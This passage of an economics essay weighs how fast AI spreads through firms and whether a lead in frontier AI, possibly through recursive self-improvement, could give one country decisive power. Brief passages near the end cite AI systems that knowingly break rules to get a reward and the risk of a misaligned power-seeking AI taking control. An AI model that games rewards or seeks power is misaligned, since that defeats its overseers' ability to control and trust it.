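*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains part of the delay. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, reorganise its records and work out new procedures. This work is an investment, but the statistics don't count most of it as one. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping while firms do the work and rising later, when the new procedures increase output.

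Suppose a firm normally produces output worth 100 a year. For two years, its workers spend a tenth of their time reorganising the firm around AI instead of producing, so output and measured productivity fall by 10 per cent while costs stay the same. From the third year, the firm produces 108 a year and its productivity is 8 per cent above normal, but it doesn't recover the lost output until the middle of the fifth year. An economist who looked at the firm in year two would conclude that AI was making it less productive.

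Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise the measured level of American total factor productivity in 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

For AI, the J-curve means that weak results today are as consistent with large gains later as with firms wasting their money, and the two cases look the same in year two. One useful sign is whether a firm is redesigning its work or has only bought chatbots for its staff, because a firm that has reorganised nothing has made no hidden investment that could produce gains later.

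### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Consumers took up AI extremely fast. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly six times the 200 million that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in 2025. This increase undermines their case for dismissing a popular chart of ChatGPT's early growth. They argued that the chart showed only curious people trying a heavily publicized app, and that growth had slowed sharply once those people had signed up.

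The distinction between having a technology and using it has held up better. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This suggests that use had been low partly because the menu was confusing, and not only because people are slow to change their habits. OpenAI fixed the menu for everybody with one update, which no maker of electric motors could have done.

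At work, how much people use AI matters more than how many people use it. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of 25 per cent in each hour of use. These figures predate the spread of coding agents, and a gain of 0.875 points would be considerable for such a new technology.

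AI has had less effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, which collected 1,719 responses online between 4 May and 8 June. The respondents came from 97 countries, and 36 per cent worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. McKinsey calls this essentially unchanged from 39 per cent in 2025 (IT Brief Australia). Over the same year, the share of organisations expanding AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 per cent.

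The survey is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools and still believed the tools had made them faster. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. A yes-or-no question about profit would also miss firms whose gains had grown from small to large. However, the share reporting both a gain of at least 5 per cent and a significant effect was flat too, at about 6 per cent.

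McKinsey found that this last group stood out for redesigning its work around AI. This finding fits the J-curve, but it also matches the advice McKinsey sells.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what people did instead of asking them. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each one first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same week would have been misleading, because many non-adopters were probably using AI privately. To check the method, they applied it to coding tools without AI.

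The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
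| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the formula for one stage of production is

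output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it no further. Output can then grow only if people do more of the remaining work or AI takes over that work too.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. They found that more new apps have launched since mid-2025, but that people used new apps no more than before in the first three months after launch. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

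These results probably understate the effect on businesses, because the study counts a release once whether it contains one new feature or ten, and it leaves out software that companies write for themselves. In-house software matters a great deal for diffusion, and companies seem to be writing more of it. 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

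### Can AI replace the missing engineers?

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, "turning its own self-replication into the crucial driver of diffusion". Ding does not answer this in his reply there. He had earlier addressed a related question on The New Bazaar, saying that even if AI helped to improve AI, people would still have to monitor and deploy the systems, and organisations would still have to adapt.

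Much of the work of adopting AI is software work, which AI agents may be able to do. A parts maker that wants AI to handle its orders has to connect a model to its stock records, its accounts and its suppliers' systems. Under diffusion theory, this takes an engineer, and such engineers are scarce. If an agent can do it for a few hundred dollars, the shortage matters much less.

One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory by hand, and small oversights kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

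Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file and two others checked it for mistakes, with up to about 64 agents running at once. The first full attempt failed within minutes because the agents kept undoing one another's work, so he changed their instructions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation then took about two days, and that the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Much of the remaining time went on getting the translated code to pass Bun's tests.

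The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. That works out to $55,000 per engineer-year, not counting his own time. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a reason to present the project favorably. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the new version is evidently in everyday use.

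Sumner says he would never have attempted the rewrite without AI. For diffusion, that may matter more than the time AI saved him. Factory owners delayed electrification because rebuilding a working factory rarely paid, and many firms keep old software for the same reason. Cheaper engineering makes more of these changes worth doing.

### Why software is the easy case

Rewriting Bun in another language was close to an ideal job for AI agents. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests, which make more than a million checks, worked on both versions. An agent could find out within minutes whether it had made a mistake, and no customer suffered in the meantime. One person could approve the result, and Bun's users didn't have to change how they worked.

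A foundry that wants AI to predict faulty castings has none of these advantages. It may have no written definition of an acceptable casting, let alone a million tests, and it might not learn that a prediction was wrong until a customer's pump breaks. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere.

Bun also had Sumner, who wrote the first version and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting the process. His account shows that one expert with agents can do the work of several experts. Diffusion theory is more concerned with firms that have no expert, and there is little evidence about them. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, but these people already knew how to program. In McKinsey's survey, health care ranked second, after technology, for building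 software instead of buying it. That is encouraging for an industry with few programmers, although only 47 people from health care answered the question.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that skilled people still matter. It employs "forward deployed engineers" who go to customers and help them use its models, which it would have little reason to do if the models could do this work alone. Some of these engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about spraying pesticides.

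These engineers are best at finding out what the customer needs, and that may be the skill that stays scarce. Narayanan expects most future work to be specifying tasks for AI and controlling how it does them. A foundry would then need someone who knows castings and can check an agent's work, but might not need a programmer. This would make computer science degrees a worse measure of a country's skill infrastructure, and training for people already in a trade a better one.

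### What agents cannot hurry

Some delays come from waiting for data and have little to do with engineering. If the foundry never recorded the temperature of each casting, an agent can install software to record it from now on, but the firm may have to wait a year or more for enough faulty castings to learn from. Narayanan argues more broadly that AI companies have already used most of what can be learned from the internet, so their systems increasingly have to learn from being used. But the systems can't be used widely until they are good enough. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

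Building a record good enough to trust also takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. A department that sees ten such cases a week would need almost six years to gather that evidence, whereas Bun's tests supplied evidence in minutes. Hospitals can pool their results and use old records in place of some new cases, but they will still need evidence however much the model improves.

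Doctors also remain liable for what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, even though the models improved far more than that over the same year. Governments could speed up adoption by settling who pays when an AI system makes a mistake, but that is a political decision and may take years.

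Physical equipment takes even longer to change. If a factory's machines last 20 years and it replaces them at a steady rate, half of today's machines will still be in use in ten years. In McKinsey's survey, 12 per cent of respondents said their organisations had moved beyond trials of AI agents in IT, but only 3 per cent said the same of manufacturing.

New firms can avoid some of these obstacles. An accountancy practice founded in 2026 has no old procedures to change, and if it charges half as much, its competitors will have to adapt or lose clients. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about this kind of competition. The pressure is likely to be strongest in services that need neither a licence nor expensive machinery, and weakest in hospitals and power stations.

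### How much is left of the two assumptions?

The assumption of a long delay now looks too general. AI reaches people with almost no delay, continuing a trend that Fink and colleagues found in other recent technologies. In software and office work, the time until it raises output could plausibly fall to several years, though Demirer and colleagues' results show that this has only partly happened even among programmers. In medicine, heavy industry and transport, it is still reasonable to expect a delay of decades.

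The assumption that skills will be scarce is the weaker of the two. AI agents already do much of the programming that adoption requires, and they are improving faster than any college can train engineers. Firms still need people who understand the business well enough to direct and check the agents, but most already employ some. A country could therefore use computing power to make up for some of its missing engineers, though this would help China less while it is short of chips.

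None of this overturns Ding's main claim. If engineers stop being the bottleneck, a country can still gain more than its rivals by using AI more widely, but its advantage will depend more on its laws, data and chips and less on its engineering schools.

Faster diffusion by itself makes a head start larger but shorter. In the earlier invented example, AI raises productivity by 30 per cent in half the economy, and adoption takes about 15 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths of its ceiling. A country that starts two years early leads by at most 2.2 percentage points. If adoption happens three times as fast, the lead peaks at 6.3 points but stays above one point for only about seven years instead of 13. The total extra output is the same in both cases, about 30 per cent of one year's production. The larger, shorter lead would therefore matter most to a country that could use those few years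 to gain something permanent.

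## Could a lead at the frontier become decisive before rivals catch up?

A country with a lead of only a few years could stay ahead permanently if it used that time to stop its rivals from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and defined it as enough to achieve "complete world domination". Iron machinery, machine tools and computers gave no country that kind of advantage. AI might, because it can help to invent better AI. Machine tools also helped to make better machine tools, but people still had to design them.

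### How a small lead could grow

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that if a machine were smarter than any person, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now use the phrase loosely for any period in which AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while on the trends of early 2025 the research work that AI systems could contribute was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much as people do, they think the world would probably get a century of technological progress in less than a decade. On their simplest model, this would require total research effort to rise 600-fold over ten years, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for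 slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, and still expect AI to exceed it.

This forecast doesn't depend on AI software improving faster and faster without extra chips, though the forecasters give that roughly even odds. Such acceleration would happen only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. If the first automated researchers built successors that performed twice as well, but those successors managed only a 50 per cent improvement, progress would slow almost immediately.

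The same head start gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose a follower is always four months behind. If the leader's systems double in capability every year, they are about 26 per cent more capable than the follower's. If they double every month, they are 16 times as capable.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and its growth rate might rise with the size of its economy. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

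Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size affects growth. With an invented value of 0.03 for k, a country that starts 10 per cent ahead pulls away like this:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

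The formula gives infinite output soon after year 30, so it can describe only part of any real growth path. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

A lead in AI can break the historical pattern only if progress compounds mainly for the leader and rivals fail to copy its systems while the gap is growing. The leader must also be able to turn better systems into power without first spreading them through its economy. If it can't, the country that adopts AI most widely could still come out ahead.

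### Does progress compound for the leader?

AI is doing more AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is not very surprising, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster.

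*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

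Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms comes back round the loop as more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates. The condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

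They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

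Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range.

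The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. Using the later estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which the engineers' own estimate would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but this calculation can't rule it out.

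AI does seem to be getting better at research. In one of Anthropic's tests, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could take over months-long research projects by mid-2028. Either prediction could come true without self-sustaining acceleration, since an AI system might build a successor that was only slightly better.

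An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Other improvements may help only in larger training runs, which require building data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If AI research needs enormous numbers of chips for experiments, a shortage of computing power will slow progress and make an intelligence explosion less likely. It will also make the leader's position safer, because a rival that steals an algorithm will get less out of it.

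Revenue creates another feedback loop, which fits Ding's theory better. When developers earn more from AI, they can buy more chips and collect more data to improve their next models. A country that used AI widely would then help pay for its own frontier research. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money. As long as investors believe in a future lead, a company can stay at the frontier without many customers.

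### Can rivals copy the leader?

Rivals have been catching up quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Graylin claims that China's lag behind the United States has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.

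Sometimes a rival needs little more than a hint to catch up. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a chart showing that the model's answers improved as it used more computing power. Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that can buy access to a better model can also train its own model on the better one's answers, a method called distillation. Rivals can also benefit from theft or leaks. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code.

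He doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. This makes a lasting American lead even less likely, because better security would not stop those researchers from making the same discoveries themselves.

These lags are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than they seem. If AI research went ten times as fast, developers would make as much progress in a four-month lag as they now make in 40 months. The follower would also be using weaker AI for its research, so the lag might grow. But a follower four months behind would soon have its own automated researchers and would know which methods had worked for the leader.

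Lags between released models also don't account for capabilities that companies withhold. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios. Restrictions like this make distillation harder, because rivals can't train on the withheld answers. They also limit how many customers can use the model's best abilities.

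Forethought thinks the best objection to its argument is that rivals could copy the leader. It expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States even if American companies lead, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Workers in a German factory might use an American AI system to learn how to build advanced robots. The American company would earn money, but the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales while Chinese companies competed for the same customers.

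Forethought therefore thinks that one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls. A small group that had seized power in Washington could also mount such an effort, since obedient AI systems could run the government and economy for them.

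A LessWrong commenter, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human researcher would know the important details and foreign governments would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

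This is a good point about spies, and it suggests that past leaks are a poor guide to a fully automated laboratory. But it assumes that the AI systems would keep the secrets, and Rendall and colleagues point to existing systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward. The laboratory would also take time to automate fully, and rivals could keep copying until then.

### Does better AI give a country power by itself?

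Cyber operations are the best candidate for a decisive lead, because a small unit can use a new model long before it spreads through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also expect an acceleration to come first in software, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works. They think AI might advance quickly in software and mathematics but much more slowly in messier fields.

To be decisive, a cyberattack would have to stop a nuclear-armed country from retaliating, not just shut down its power stations. Graylin argues that the leader would have to launch an untested system in an all-out surprise attack before its advantage disappeared, perhaps within weeks or months, and that the response would be devastating.

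Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. They also cite writers who compare humans guessing at a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to doubt Fearon's confidence, but it doesn't support a government that is counting on a decisive advantage either.

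Winning a war may also not be enough to control the loser. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact.

These examples show that a stronger country can't always impose its values without sacrificing more than it is willing to. They are less useful for judging whether it could keep a rival weak. No outside power has much reason to conquer North Sentinel, and a country with a decisive advantage in AI might only want to stop other countries from building their own AI. That would be easier than governing China, although it would still mean controlling what a nuclear power did in its own data centres.

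Economic dominance would take longer because it depends on factories, power stations and robots. In an appendix, Forethought asks whether a single AI company could outgrow the world. It imagines a company with $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, the company's machines could double their own number about once a year. The company would then need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, long enough for many rivals to catch up. If the machines could double every month instead, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling would be more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

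The first robots would also need human builders. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general-purpose robots of 2025 to "an extremely drunk person", though they expect rapid improvement. They think industrial growth would start gradually and speed up once robots could build more robots, with output eventually doubling every few years or even every few months.

The country with the best AI models may not have the fastest industrial growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states could expand their industry faster, because they can save more of their income and ignore environmental rules. China already installs most of the world's new industrial robots, so American software might be most valuable in Chinese factories, if China managed to copy it.

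Trade makes a decisive lead even harder to achieve. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the other three quarters could trade with one another and grow faster. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. For the United States alone, Forethought relies partly on the precedent of Britain, whose share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent.

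Britain's rise shows that a technological revolution can greatly increase one country's share of the world economy, but it supports diffusion theory at least as much as it supports the importance of a lead at the frontier. The rise took generations, and in Ding's account it came from the slow spread of iron machinery through many industries.

### How much better would the leader's AI have to be?

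In the earlier two-country example, country A adopted a technology early in 30 per cent of its economy, while country B adopted it later in 70 per cent. Both gained 30 per cent wherever they used it, and B ended up richer. To match B, A would need a gain of 70 per cent wherever it used the technology, about 2.3 times B's gain.

A could get that larger gain by always having newer AI, provided the technology was improving fast enough:

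| A's lead over B | How often the gain from each use must double |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Every 3.3 months |
| 1 year | Every 10 months |
| 2 years | Every 20 months |

For a four-month lead to become decisive, the economic value of AI would have to grow much faster than any productivity figures have shown. A two-year lead could more plausibly become decisive, but only if A kept its best systems from B the whole time.

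A would also have to keep its lead in AI for as long as it wanted to remain level with B. Once progress slowed, B would obtain equally good AI and use it in more than twice as much of its economy. Better AI might be easier to adopt and so raise A's ceiling above 30 per cent, but B would benefit in the same way when its own models improved.

Forethought also expects an economic lead to fade eventually. The leader would run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up, unless the leader had already taken resources that they could not get later. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. However, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse are much more cautious about space in an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page. They give about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space would bring the first country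 there a big lead that rivals could recover from, and about a 5 per cent chance that it would make a decisive advantage possible.

### Would a decisive lead justify a race?

A race would be dangerous even if progress did compound, rivals could not copy it and the leader gained overwhelming power. The danger comes partly from the size of the prize. Mateusz discusses *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If governments know that the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the others, a government that expects to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the leader or attack it first.

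Rendall and colleagues think sabotage might fail and war is far from certain. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan raises the risk of war because it supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

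The winner might also lose control of its own AI. A race leaves less time for alignment research, and if the winning system did not share its makers' goals, the AI would hold the decisive advantage, not the country that built it. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. It could, but only if the government used that time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, as it has shown little concern about alignment.

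Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that without a race, the United States has a 60 per cent chance of being first to a decisive advantage, and there is a 10 per cent chance that war or loss of control ruins everything whoever is first. Racing raises those chances to 80 and 30 per cent:

| Outcome | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wins | 54% | 56% |
| China wins | 36% | 14% |
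| Ruin for both | 10% | 30% |

Racing hardly improves the chance of an American victory. It mainly replaces Chinese victories with ruin, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as ruin. But if a race raised the chance of ruin only to 12 per cent, the United States would win about 70 per cent of the time, and many more people would reasonably choose to race. People who agree that AI could be decisive can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how much danger it would add.

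They may also disagree about whether China would race anyway, in which case American restraint would do less to reduce the danger.

Even if the United States won the race, most Americans might not benefit. Rendall and colleagues warn that a national monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reduce that risk by spreading data centres and chip manufacturing across several democracies, and by keeping advanced AI available to many companies and countries. Both measures would make it harder for anyone, including the United States, to gain a decisive advantage.
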